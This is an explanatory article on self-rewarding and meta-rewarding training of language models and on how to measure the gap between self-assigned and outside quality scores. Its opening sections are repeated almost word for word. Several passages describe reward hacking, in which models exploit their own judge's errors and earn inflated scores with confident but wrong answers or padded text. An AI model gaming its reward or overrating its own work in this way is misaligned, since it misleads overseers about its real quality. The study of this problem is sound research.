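# Do self-rewarding language models overrate themselves more with each training round? Comparing self-assigned and outside quality scores

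## How does a self-rewarding loop work?

Self-rewarding training is a way of improving a language model with its own feedback. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on the scores, so that answers resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely. The new version of the model then repeats the process. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the form of the method that later experiments build on. They proposed it because, they argued, models meant to surpass people will need better feedback than people can give.

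In a self-rewarding loop, a model scores its own answers and trains on those scores. If the scores rise, the answers may have improved, but the model may also have become more lenient toward all answers or toward its own in particular. Telling these cases apart requires an outside score, meaning a rating of the same answers by humans, by an independent judge or from an answer key that the training never uses.

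### Judges, preference pairs and DPO

In this literature, a judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared such judges with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of crowd users. Strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) notes that judges have since become a standard substitute for human annotation, both for comparing finished models and for supplying the reward in training. However, the 80% figure comes from judges outside any training loop, and I would not expect it to carry over automatically to a judge repeatedly trained on its own verdicts.

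## How does a self-rewarding loop work?

In self-rewarding training, a language model supplies its own feedback. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and trains on the scores, so that answers resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely. The new version of the model then repeats the process. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the form of the method that later experiments build on in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued for it on the grounds that models meant to surpass people will need better feedback than people can give.

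In a self-rewarding loop, a model scores its own answers and trains on those scores. If the scores rise, the answers may have improved, but the model may also have become more lenient toward all answers, or toward its own in particular. The loop's own scores would rise in each case, so telling the cases apart requires an outside score, meaning a rating of the same answers by humans, by an independent judge or from an answer key that the training never uses.

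### Judges, preference pairs and DPO

In this literature, a judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared such judges with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of crowd users. Strong models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) notes that judges have since become a standard substitute for human annotation, both for comparing finished models and for supplying the reward in training. But the 80% figure comes from judges outside any training loop, and it may not hold for a judge that is repeatedly trained on its own verdicts.

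The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses one model to write answers and another to judge them. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model against it. Yuan and colleagues argued that the human data limits such a system, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the language model. In their loop, the same model writes the answers and judges them.

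Large developers now do something similar. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI compares its own answers against rubrics on subjective tasks such as creative writing. Its critic is continually corrected using results from tasks with checkable answers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the network that writes the answers also acts as the reward model on tasks that are hard to verify, with only a small set of human annotations. Both systems use reinforcement learning, whereas the self-rewarding loop uses preference pairs.

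A preference pair consists of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. It carries no record of how far apart the two were. The usual mathematical account of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, assigns each answer a hidden reward r and sets

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73% for the response with the higher reward, whether the rewards are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102.

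Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on these pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model can stand in for one. Take a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training, and define the implicit reward of an answer y as

h(y) = β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may stray from the reference. An answer gets a high h by becoming more probable than it used to be. The loss for one pair is

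−log σ( h(winner) − h(loser) ).

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The formula has no term for whether the winner is a good answer, so training relies entirely on the judgement of the labeller, which in a self-rewarding loop is the model itself.

### One round of self-rewarding

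Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and two small sets of human-derived data. The first held 3,200 good answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. The second held 1,630 worked examples of judging. Open Assistant contains human rankings of answers but no written assessments, so the researchers fine-tuned a model on the good answers, had it write assessments, and kept those whose scores ranked the answers as the humans had. They also removed some of the examples that gave a score of 4, because that score was so common. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on both sets produced M₁, the model that enters the loop.

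One round then goes as follows.

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts after seeing eight examples. Filters remove near-duplicates and unsuitable items.
2. M₁ writes four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
3. M₁ reads each answer next to a rubric, writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with a score out of 5. It does this three times per answer, because the scores vary from run to run, and the mean becomes the self-assigned score.
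4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the winner of a preference pair and the lowest-scoring one the loser. If the two scores are equal, the researchers discard the pair.
5. DPO on the collected pairs turns M₁ into M₂.

The next round repeats this with M₂ as writer and judge, and yields M₃. The first round supplied 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

The rubric is additive. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for being clear, direct, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and the fifth is for being expert, engaging and free of padding. There is no separate point for being correct. The format matters a good deal. Before any training in judging, the model agreed with humans on which of two answers was better 65.1% of the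 time with this rubric, but only 26.6% of the time with a rival prompt that presented five grades of quality as multiple choice.

Training after M₁ uses no further judging examples. The judge still changes, because it shares all its parameters with the writer, and it improves according to the researchers' own measurements.

### From scores to a training pair

In this invented example, the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" Answers A, C and D explain, with varying clarity, that water expands as it freezes and so becomes less dense. Answer B wrongly attributes this to trapped air bubbles. The judge scores each answer three times, with a maximum of 5 per score. The last three columns show each answer's mean score under three kinds of misjudgment.

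| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Every score 1 higher | Every score 2 higher | Only B overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.33 |
| B | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| C | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Resulting pair | | C over B | A, C or D over B | none | B over D |

With the original scores, C beats B, and A and D go unused. The pair would have been the same if the judge had added a third of a point to every mean. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same optimal model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. A judge could therefore score recipes too high and algebra too low without affecting the training, as long as it shifted the scores of all answers to a given prompt by the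 same amount. Average self-assigned scores can climb this way for several rounds while the training pairs stay the same.

This holds until the scores reach the maximum. With one point added to every score, three answers tie at the top and the scores no longer show which is best. With two points added, all the answers tie and the prompt yields no pair. Yuan and colleagues saw this happen when they left out the judging examples. The model sometimes failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give typically converged to 4. From the same number of new prompts, they could collect only 541 pairs in one round and 429 in the next. Uniform leniency mostly reduces the amount of training data, without pushing the training in a wrong direction.

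An error that favours particular answers can change which answer wins. In the last column, the judge has overrated B, perhaps because B is confident and tidy, and B now beats a correct answer. DPO makes the air-bubble explanation more likely, and the next round starts from there. The average over the four answers rises from 4.08 to 4.50 in this case, and to 4.83 when every score rises by a point, even though the one-point rise is less harmful. The rise in the average self-assigned score is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the judge's errors do.

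### Meta-rewarding

The self-rewarding loop trains the writer directly but the judge only incidentally. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) considered this a serious weakness. They reasoned that if the judge does not improve, the writer will soon stop improving too, or will start to exploit the judge's mistakes (reward hacking). They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model is prompted to choose the more accurate of two judgments of an answer.

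They started with a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and first fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the earlier work. They then ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. In every round, the model wrote seven answers per prompt and judged each answer eleven times with the same 5-point rubric, for roughly 385,000 judgments a round. The 5-point scale often leaves answers tied, and averaging over more judgments helps to separate them, though early tests showed no benefit beyond eleven. The writer's preference pairs came from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, much as before, but an added rule favoured shorter answers among those with similar scores.

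The judge's pairs take more work to build. For each prompt, the procedure picks the answer whose eleven scores vary the most, on the theory that the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge sees the question, that answer, the rubric and two of the judgments, then reasons in writing and picks the better judgment. It compares every two judgments in both orders, since a model may favor one because of its position. Eleven judgments form 55 combinations, so a single answer can require 110 comparisons.

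Wu and colleagues then correct for position by weighting the wins. If judgments shown first win 60% of all comparisons, a win from first position counts 0.4 and a win from second position counts 0.6. They use the weighted wins to compute an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for each judgment. They do this with the Bradley-Terry formula again, which finds the ratings whose differences best predict which judgment won each comparison. The judgment with the highest Elo score becomes the winner of a preference pair and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. The researchers drop pairs in which the winning judgment is very long, because they found that the meta-judge tended to choose wordy judgments.

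DPO then trains on both answer pairs and judgment pairs in the first two of the four rounds, and on answer pairs alone in the last two. The weighting had not eliminated the meta-judge's position bias, and Wu and colleagues write that this bias hindered further improvement in the third round.

None of this brings in outside information. The model itself picks the winning judgment, and the meta-judge gets no training pairs of its own. In the simpler loop, each training pair compares two answers, so equal leniency toward both cancels out, as in the air-bubble example. A judgment pair instead compares two scores for the same answer, say a 5 and a 4. If the meta-judge tends to pick the more generous score, DPO trains the judge to score all answers higher.

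### Where error enters

Error can come from the judge, which may score an answer wrongly, and from the loop's selection of the answers it scores highest. The selection does harm even when the judge's mistakes average out to zero. Each score combines the answer's quality with the judge's mistake, and the highest of seven scores is more likely than the others to include a mistake in the answer's favour. DPO then trains the writer to produce more of whatever earned that score, so the next batch of answers will contain more of what the judge overrates, though the judge may not have changed. Yuan and colleagues left open whether this kind of reward hacking happens in their loop, and under what circumstances.

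In practice the judge does change, because the same parameters write and judge, so training the writer on bad labels can also make the judge worse. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this coupling in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task and used GPT-5 as the outside standard for both the quality of the model's answers and the accuracy of its verdicts on them. They then deliberately flipped a share of the correct self-assigned labels. One version kept the judge frozen, and the other let it change along with the writer. Both versions shared the same first update, so any later difference comes from the judge's retraining.

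When 72.1% of the labels still agreed with GPT-5 after flipping, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points by the third round if the judge was retrained with the writer, and by 0.1 points if the judge stayed frozen. When only 17.0% agreed, the further losses were 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. The experiment deliberately added errors and tested one small model on one task, so the sizes of these losses are a poor guide to what happens in a loop without added errors. But the comparison isolates the effect of retraining the judge with the writer, which caused most of the later damage in both settings.

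## How is the gap between self-assigned and outside scores measured?

Measuring the gap takes two scores for the same answers, one from the model itself and one from outside the loop. Let s(a,b) be the mean score that model M_a, acting as judge, gives to M_b's answers, and let e(b) be the mean outside score for M_b's answers. The gap at round t is

G_t = s(t,t) − e(t).

If a model gives its own answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 and human raters give them 3.6, the gap is 0.2. A single gap is weak evidence about the effect of self-rewarding, because the model may have overrated itself just as much before self-rewarding training began. The relevant measure is the change in the gap between rounds, with the prompts, the rubric and the source of the outside score held fixed.

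The answers should also be random samples. Using only the winners of preference pairs would make the gap look too large, because the loop favours answers the judge has overrated.

### Splitting the growth

Suppose the gap grows between rounds 1 and 3. By definition, the growth is

G₃ − G₁ = [s(3,3) − e(3)] − [s(1,1) − e(1)].

Now add and subtract s(1,3), the score that the old judge gives to the new answers. The total stays the same, but it separates into two parts:

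G₃ − G₁ = [s(3,3) − s(1,3)] + { [s(1,3) − s(1,1)] − [e(3) − e(1)] }.

The term in square brackets before the plus sign is judge drift. Two versions of the judge score the same answers, so any difference comes from the judge. The term in curly brackets is unearned gain. It keeps the judge fixed at round 1 while the answers change, then subtracts any improvement in the outside score.

These invented numbers show the calculation.

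| | M₁'s answers | M₃'s answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score from judge M₁ | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Score from judge M₃ | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Outside score | 3.6 | 3.8 |

The gap grew by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Judge drift accounts for 4.7 − 4.2 = 0.5 of that growth. The remaining 0.2 is unearned gain, because the frozen judge's scores rose by 0.4 and the outside scores by only 0.2. The model's own scores rose by 0.9, of which 0.2 is real improvement.

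Drift may correct an earlier error. If M₁ scored answers too low, a later judge that scores the same answers higher may be more accurate, and the gap would then start below zero and rise toward zero. Unearned gain is more clearly a problem, because it means the answers have moved toward something the original judge already overrated.

The formula doesn't use the 4.1 in the table, but that score is worth collecting because it lets us measure the judge's drift on the old answers, which was only 0.3. Using that figure would split the same growth of 0.7 into 0.3 of drift and 0.4 of unearned gain. The two splits differ because M₃ scored both sets of answers higher than M₁ did, but by a larger margin for its own. M₃ could be favouring itself, or it might recognise merits that M₁ missed. Collecting the extra score requires a saved copy of each model and one more scoring run, but no additional outside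 scores.

### Other statistics for the same gap

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, defined two statistics for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. The first is bias:

Bias = (1/n) · Σ ( E[θ̂_i] − θ_i ).

Here θ̂_i is the model's score for its own answer i, E[θ̂_i] is its expected score over repeated judgments, and θ_i is the answer's true quality, ideally as scored by a human who follows the same rules. The formula is G_t written as an average over answers. As in any average, overrating and underrating cancel, so a judge that underrates one answer by 3 points and overrates three others by 1 point each has zero bias.

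Xu and colleagues therefore added distance skewness, which measures how lopsided the errors are. If x_i is the error on answer i and γ is the point around which the errors should be symmetric, here zero, then

dSkew = 1 − Σ |x_i − x_j| / Σ |x_i + x_j − 2γ|,

with both sums running over all pairs i and j. The errors −1, −1, 1 and 1 give a value of 0, because they are perfectly symmetric. The errors −3, 1, 1 and 1 give 1 − 24/36, or about 0.33, although their mean is also zero. Four errors of +1 give the maximum of 1.

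Distance skewness measures how lopsided the errors are, but not in which direction. Reversing the sign of every error leaves it unchanged, so it can fall as a judge goes from harsh to neutral and then rise as the judge becomes lenient. It is therefore useful only alongside the bias. Lopsided errors matter in a self-rewarding loop because one badly overrated answer, like the air-bubble explanation earlier, can win its preference pair even when the average bias is zero.

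When a judge marks separate criteria as met or unmet, one can count how many it wrongly credits and how many it wrongly rejects. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge that supplied the training reward with a stronger judge. In one run on medical questions, the training judge credited 41.5% of criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and rejected 2.5% that the stronger judge credited. The gap is the difference, 39 points. Almost all the errors were in one direction, so few cancelled out in the average.

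For answers that are either right or wrong, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, defined the gap as the judge's pass rate minus true accuracy. Write A for accuracy, FPR for the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FNR for the share of right answers that it rejects. The pass rate is A(1 − FNR) + (1 − A)FPR, so

gap = (1 − A) · FPR − A · FNR.

Suppose that 40% of answers are right, and that the judge accepts 30% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. It then passes 54% of answers, and the gap is 14 points. If accuracy rises to 50% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the pass rate rises to 60% but the gap shrinks to 10 points. So if accuracy and the gap both rise, at least one of the error rates must have changed.

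The formula also caps the gap at 1 − A, the share of wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time can overrate itself by at most 10 points on this measure, even if it marks every wrong answer correct. Comparing gaps between strong and weak models is therefore misleading without also reporting the false-positive rate.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer, using one of several judges as the reward, and also checked every attempt with rule-based tests. They measured the change in the gap directly, as the change in the judge's pass rate minus the change in the rule-based pass rate. The judges were separate models that stayed fixed while the agent trained, so there was no judge drift. If the rules were right, any growth in the gap was therefore unearned gain.

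Over 75 training steps, the pass rate under a judge called CUAJudge rose by 30.1 points and the rule-based rate by 5.1, which leaves 25.0 points unconfirmed by the rules. The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the rule-based rate. CUAJudge started out stricter than the rules, with a gap of −7.4 points, and ended at +17.7. Another judge, OS-Themis, went from −16.9 to −13.9. Measuring the gap only at the end of training would correctly show that OS-Themis was stricter than the rules, but not that its gap had moved up by about 3 points.

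### Why rankings can improve while scores inflate

Many studies of judges report a rank correlation, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of answers matches people's. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues tested their judge on 190 held-out prompts with 580 human-ranked answers, using Spearman correlation and the rate of agreement. They had no human rankings for answers from their starting model, so they used GPT-4's judgments instead. These tests are reasonable for a judge that has to pick better and worse answers, but they cannot detect an overall rise in its scores.

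A judge can become better at ranking answers while also becoming far more lenient. For example, if humans score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, an early judge might score them 2, 1, 3 and 4. Because it swaps the bottom two, its Spearman correlation with the humans is 0.8, but its average score matches theirs. A later judge could give the same answers 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. Its correlation is 1, but it overrates the answers by 1.75 points on average.

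A judge that gives every answer the average human score has a gap of zero but is useless for building preference pairs, so a gap near zero is no evidence that the training signal is good. Correlation with human scores has a different limit, since it can be high even if the judge's scale has shifted since the previous round.

Even the correlation can mislead if it is computed across all prompts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) analysed GPT-5's scores for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. The correlation with reference scores was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. When GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over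 random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

A self-rewarding loop builds its training pairs by comparing answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for judging the quality of those pairs. The gap between self-assigned and outside scores is a difference in score levels and must be measured separately.

### Choosing an outside yardstick

Where answer keys exist, they provide the cleanest outside score, because writing style can't influence it. In Zhou's version, which he calls a hidden anchor, a program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and neither the judge nor the training process ever has access to the result. But this method works only for tasks with a checkable answer, and much of what self-rewarding is meant to improve, such as advice or explanation, has none.

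Answer keys and rules also give wrong verdicts when a task allows more than one good outcome. Wan and colleagues ran an AI judge on about 1,000 attempts at computer tasks, and its verdict differed from the rule-based one in 71. A person who re-checked these without knowing which verdict was which agreed with the judge in 48. On another benchmark, which had human labels, the rules correctly identified only 55.9% of the successful attempts.

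Errors of this kind can create a gap even when the judge is accurate. If a rule recognises 56% of true successes and never accepts a failure, it registers a 10-point rise in the agent's real success rate as 5.6 points. A perfectly accurate judge would then appear to overstate the gain by 4.4 points. The unconfirmed growth that Wan and colleagues report for their own judge, 4.2 points, is about this size, so I would not treat it as strong evidence of overrating. The 25.0 points for CUAJudge are much harder to explain this way, because the rules would have had to miss most of the agent's real improvement.

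A judge model outside the training loop can score almost any output with little effort, but it may make the same mistakes as the self-judge. Zhou had judges from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) score the same wrong answers after self-rewarding training. All three accepted 581 of them, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were unrelated. When the outside judge accepts the same wrong answers as the self-judge, both scores rise and the measured gap is too small. Requiring several judges to agree helps less than one might hope, because the judges share errors.

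Human raters are the natural standard for open-ended answers, provided that they don't know which model wrote each answer. They should see answers from all rounds in shuffled order, and researchers should collect the ratings together. If one group rates round 1 in spring and another rates round 3 in autumn, any difference in strictness between the groups becomes part of e(3) − e(1).

People make errors too. Zhou cites earlier work in which humans, like reward models, preferred convincingly written answers to correct ones. Wan and colleagues had an expert judge 278 deliberately difficult agent attempts, and the expert's judgments matched the benchmark's final labels only 80.9% of the time. Other annotators had produced those labels, checking each one twice and reviewing suspicious cases. So one careful person's judgment is a noisy measurement, at least on hard cases.

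For checkable tasks, I would use an answer key and have people inspect a sample of its disagreements with the judge. For open-ended tasks, the practical choice is to have an independent judge score most of the answers and people blindly rate a random subset from every round. The human ratings are needed to check whether the independent judge also overrates the answers.

### Putting the scores on one scale

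Subtracting an outside score from a self-assigned score makes sense only if a 4 means the same thing in both. The simplest solution is to give the raters the model's own rubric. Even then, people and models may use the scale differently. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the usual difference between judge and human at half a point or more on a 5-point scale, which would be enough to hide the unearned gain in the example above.

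One remedy is to collect human ratings for a small anchor set and fit a conversion. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a set of 50 to 100 items and, in its simpler version, a straight line:

human score ≈ α + β · judge score.

The intercept α corrects for a judge that scores too high or too low overall, and the slope β corrects for one whose scores span too narrow or too wide a range.

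A linear conversion between two scoring scales doesn't always fit. Xu and colleagues compared models' scores for their own translations with scores from BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference version. BLEURT runs from roughly 0 to 1. The models followed a scheme designed for human raters, which runs from −25 to 0 and deducts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Xu and colleagues used quantile mapping to convert between the two scales.

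1. Gather translations that have both a BLEURT score and a human score. Xu and colleagues had 28,125 from a public competition.
2. Sort each set of scores separately and work out the percentile of every score.
3. Build a function that links each BLEURT score to the human score at the same percentile.
4. Apply that function to the new BLEURT scores.

If a BLEURT score of 0.6 and a human score of −8 are both at the 30th percentile, then 0.6 becomes −8. The mapping preserves BLEURT's ordering of the translations, including its mistakes. It matches only the overall distributions, so it would do this even if BLEURT's ranking were unrelated to quality. It also assumes that the relationship learned from the competition holds for the new translations, which were from languages such as Yoruba and Igbo. As a check, Xu and colleagues had one graduate student rate 50 examples from the start and the end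 of the process for three of the models. Like the BLEURT scores, the student's ratings showed no measurable improvement in quality.

Researchers who convert the two sets of scores to a common scale should fit the conversion once, on round-1 answers, and keep it fixed in later rounds. If they refitted a quantile map every round to match the self-assigned scores to the outside scores, the two averages would agree by construction, however lenient the judge had become.

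### Does a constant bias cancel?

If the biases of the outside judge and the self-judge stay constant across rounds, most of these problems affect the size of the gap but not its growth. For example, if an outside judge adds half a point to every answer, e(1) and e(3) are both half a point too high, but the difference between them is still right.

Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o mini's kept climbing to 72%. Yang and colleagues decline to interpret the size of the gap, but they point out that a fixed bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises.

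A falling outside score is stronger evidence of growing overrating than a widening gap, because a gap can widen merely when one judge uses a narrower range of scores. Suppose the outside judge awards half a point for every full point of real improvement. If the model truly improves by 0.4 and raises its own score by the same amount, the outside score rises by only 0.2, and the gap widens by 0.2 even though the model has not overrated its improvement. Comparing rounds removes a constant difference between the judges but not a difference in scale, which is one reason to calibrate the scores even when only the trend is of interest.

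The argument fails when the bias depends on how an answer is written and training changes how the model writes. Suppose the outside judge overrates answers in a confident, tidy style by an amount b, and a share p_t of the answers in round t have that style. The judge reports e(t) + b · p_t, and the error in the measured improvement is

b · (p₃ − p₁).

This error is zero only if b is zero or the style is equally common in both rounds. If b is 0.5 and the style's share rises from 20% to 60%, the error is 0.2, which is the entire outside improvement in the earlier example. True quality has then not changed, and the unearned gain is 0.4 instead of 0.2. If the outside judge instead dislikes the style by the same amount, the same scores would mean a true improvement of 0.4 and no unearned gain.

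We should expect a judge's bias to change in a self-rewarding loop. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats familiar biases, such as a preference for long answers or for a judge's own model family, as miscalibration within particular groups of answers. The total bias then depends on the mix of answers, and self-rewarding shifts that mix toward answers the judge scores highly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions would hold under a constant bias but not under one that varies with the answers. They therefore also examined the text and found that late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. I find this fairly convincing in their case, but the evidence comes from reading the answers, not from comparing the two score curves.

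Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, offer a direct test of whether a new model's style has changed the relationship between a judge's score and quality. Using answers from one model, they fit a function f that converts the judge's score s into a predicted outside score. For each new model, they collect a small number of outside scores y (they recommend about 50 to 200) and check whether the average of y − f(s) is zero. The prompts can be identical throughout because the test is for changes caused by the new model's style.

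In the main experiment, five model set-ups answered nearly 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The inexpensive GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers, and GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. A conversion from judge scores to reference scores, learned from one set-up, remained accurate for a repeat of that set-up, a larger model and a different system prompt. It failed for a model told to be unhelpful, giving scores that were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

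The test also works for a self-rewarding loop. Suppose, for example, that a frozen judge M₁ overrates round 1 answers by 0.2, so the conversion f fitted on that round subtracts 0.2. In round 3, M₁ gives the new answers an average of 4.2, and f predicts an outside score of 4.0. If the actual outside score is 3.8, the average difference of −0.2 is the unearned gain with its sign reversed, so testing whether the conversion still holds is the same as testing whether the unearned gain is zero.

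The test is reliable only if its labels are accurate. If the labels come from another language model with preferences similar to the judge's, the difference may be close to zero even though both sets of scores are wrong. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so Landesberg and Narayan suggest repeating the check within each tenth of the score range when more precision is needed.

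### How many ratings are enough?

The scores from different rounds belong to the same prompts, and the analysis should make use of that. For each prompt i, compute the change in its gap,

d_i = [s_i(3,3) − e_i(3)] − [s_i(1,1) − e_i(1)],

and average over prompts. An easy prompt tends to get high scores in every round, and the subtraction removes this shared component. An approximate 95% confidence interval is the mean of d_i plus or minus 1.96 · SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation of the d_i and n is the number of prompts. The same method works for drift and unearned gain separately.

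If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a 95% confidence interval from 50 prompts extends 0.42 points either way. That is narrow enough to establish a growth of 0.7 points, but not an unearned gain of 0.2, which would take about 216 prompts just to distinguish from zero. Small human studies can therefore detect a large gap without being able to determine where it came from.

With a fixed number of ratings, it is usually better to cover more prompts than to have several people rate each answer. A second rater reduces only the noise in the ratings, while a new prompt also reduces the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Some answers still need more than one rater, to show how much raters disagree and whether one is unusually strict. Each rater should also rate answers from every round, so that their strictness cancels out when rounds are compared.

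When scores cluster at a few values or each prompt has several answers, bootstrapping is safer than the formula. It draws prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Each prompt has to be drawn with all its answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Landesberg used 1,000 resamples, and Zhou used 10,000 for an experiment on code.

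Right-or-wrong verdicts have their own statistical methods. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose verdict changed between rounds and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain. Wilson intervals suit rates near zero or one, where the usual confidence interval formula is unreliable. In one of Zhou's experiments, a judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the Wilson interval still included false-positive rates of up to 1%.

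If the outside scores come from a calibrated judge, the confidence interval must account for uncertainty in the calibration. Landesberg and Narayan found that 95% intervals built from raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions, because the intervals were narrow and centred on the wrong number. Coverage rose to about 95% when they calibrated the scores, then refitted the calibration and corrected its remaining bias in each bootstrap draw.

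All these intervals describe particular trained models and leave out the variation between training runs, which can be large. When Zhou repeated one experiment with five random seeds, the judge's pass rate rose significantly in three runs but not in the other two. A thousand ratings of any one run would have given a precise estimate, but the conclusion would have depended on which run was rated. A claim about self-rewarding as a method therefore needs several training runs as well as many prompts.

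## What did the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding experiments find?

In both founding studies, outside judges rated the models' answers higher after several rounds of training. The evidence that the models also became better judges is weaker, and neither study measured the gap between self-assigned and outside scores. A few later experiments recorded both scores, which stayed close in some experiments and diverged in others, even for the same model on the same task.

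### Did the answers get better?

Yuan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. M₁, which had not yet trained on its own scores, won 9.94% of the comparisons, M₂ won 15.38% and M₃ won 20.44%. GPT-4 also compared the models directly on 256 other prompts. It preferred M₂ to M₁ on 55.5% of them and M₁ to M₂ on 11.7%, with the rest tied. M₃ beat M₂ on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%.

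The researchers also rated answers themselves. For 50 prompts, they compared each round's answer with one from a baseline model fine-tuned only on human-written answers. Three researchers judged each pair by majority vote, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The advantage over the baseline grew each round, as it had when GPT-4 was the judge. This is the only human evidence in either founding study about answers the loop produced. It is fairly weak because a win rate near 50% on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 points. The later answers were also much longer, which may have let the raters guess which model wrote them.

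The loop also had outside help in deciding when to stop each DPO run. The researchers saved the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare its answers on 253 prompts with those from the previous save. They may therefore have stopped a run before the model had learned to exploit its own judge much, and a loop without this check might do worse.

The outside measures don't all move in the same direction:

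| Outside measure | M₁ | M₂ | M₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (GPT-4 judges) | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 (GPT-4 judges) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K, school maths (answer key) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |
| ARC Challenge, science questions (answer key) | 57.51% | 54.51% | 53.13% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions (answer key) | 35.48% | 33.07% | 31.86% |
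| MMLU, exam questions (answer key) | 69.34% | 69.31% | 69.37% |

The scores that depend on GPT-4's preferences rose, while those that depend on answer keys stayed level or fell. Yuan and colleagues note that their training prompts had little to do with these benchmarks, and that other kinds of preference training have caused similar small losses. ARC is also scored by which option the model assigns the highest probability, not by an answer it writes. The fall on GSM8K is small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, the answer-key results give no sign that the model came to know more or reason better. The researchers think the training mainly helps the model use what it already knows, since its win rate did not improve on mathematics and logical reasoning.

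In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues used the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts AlpacaEval results statistically for answer length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 22.9%, rose to 25.5% after fine-tuning on the judging examples, and reached 39.4% after four rounds of meta-rewarding. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same rule favouring shorter answers reached 35.5%, so about three quarters of the total improvement did not require the meta-judge.

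The meta-judge's contribution is less clear on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions. Meta-rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Self-rewarding had been slightly ahead after the third round. Both methods clearly improved on the starting model's 20.6%.

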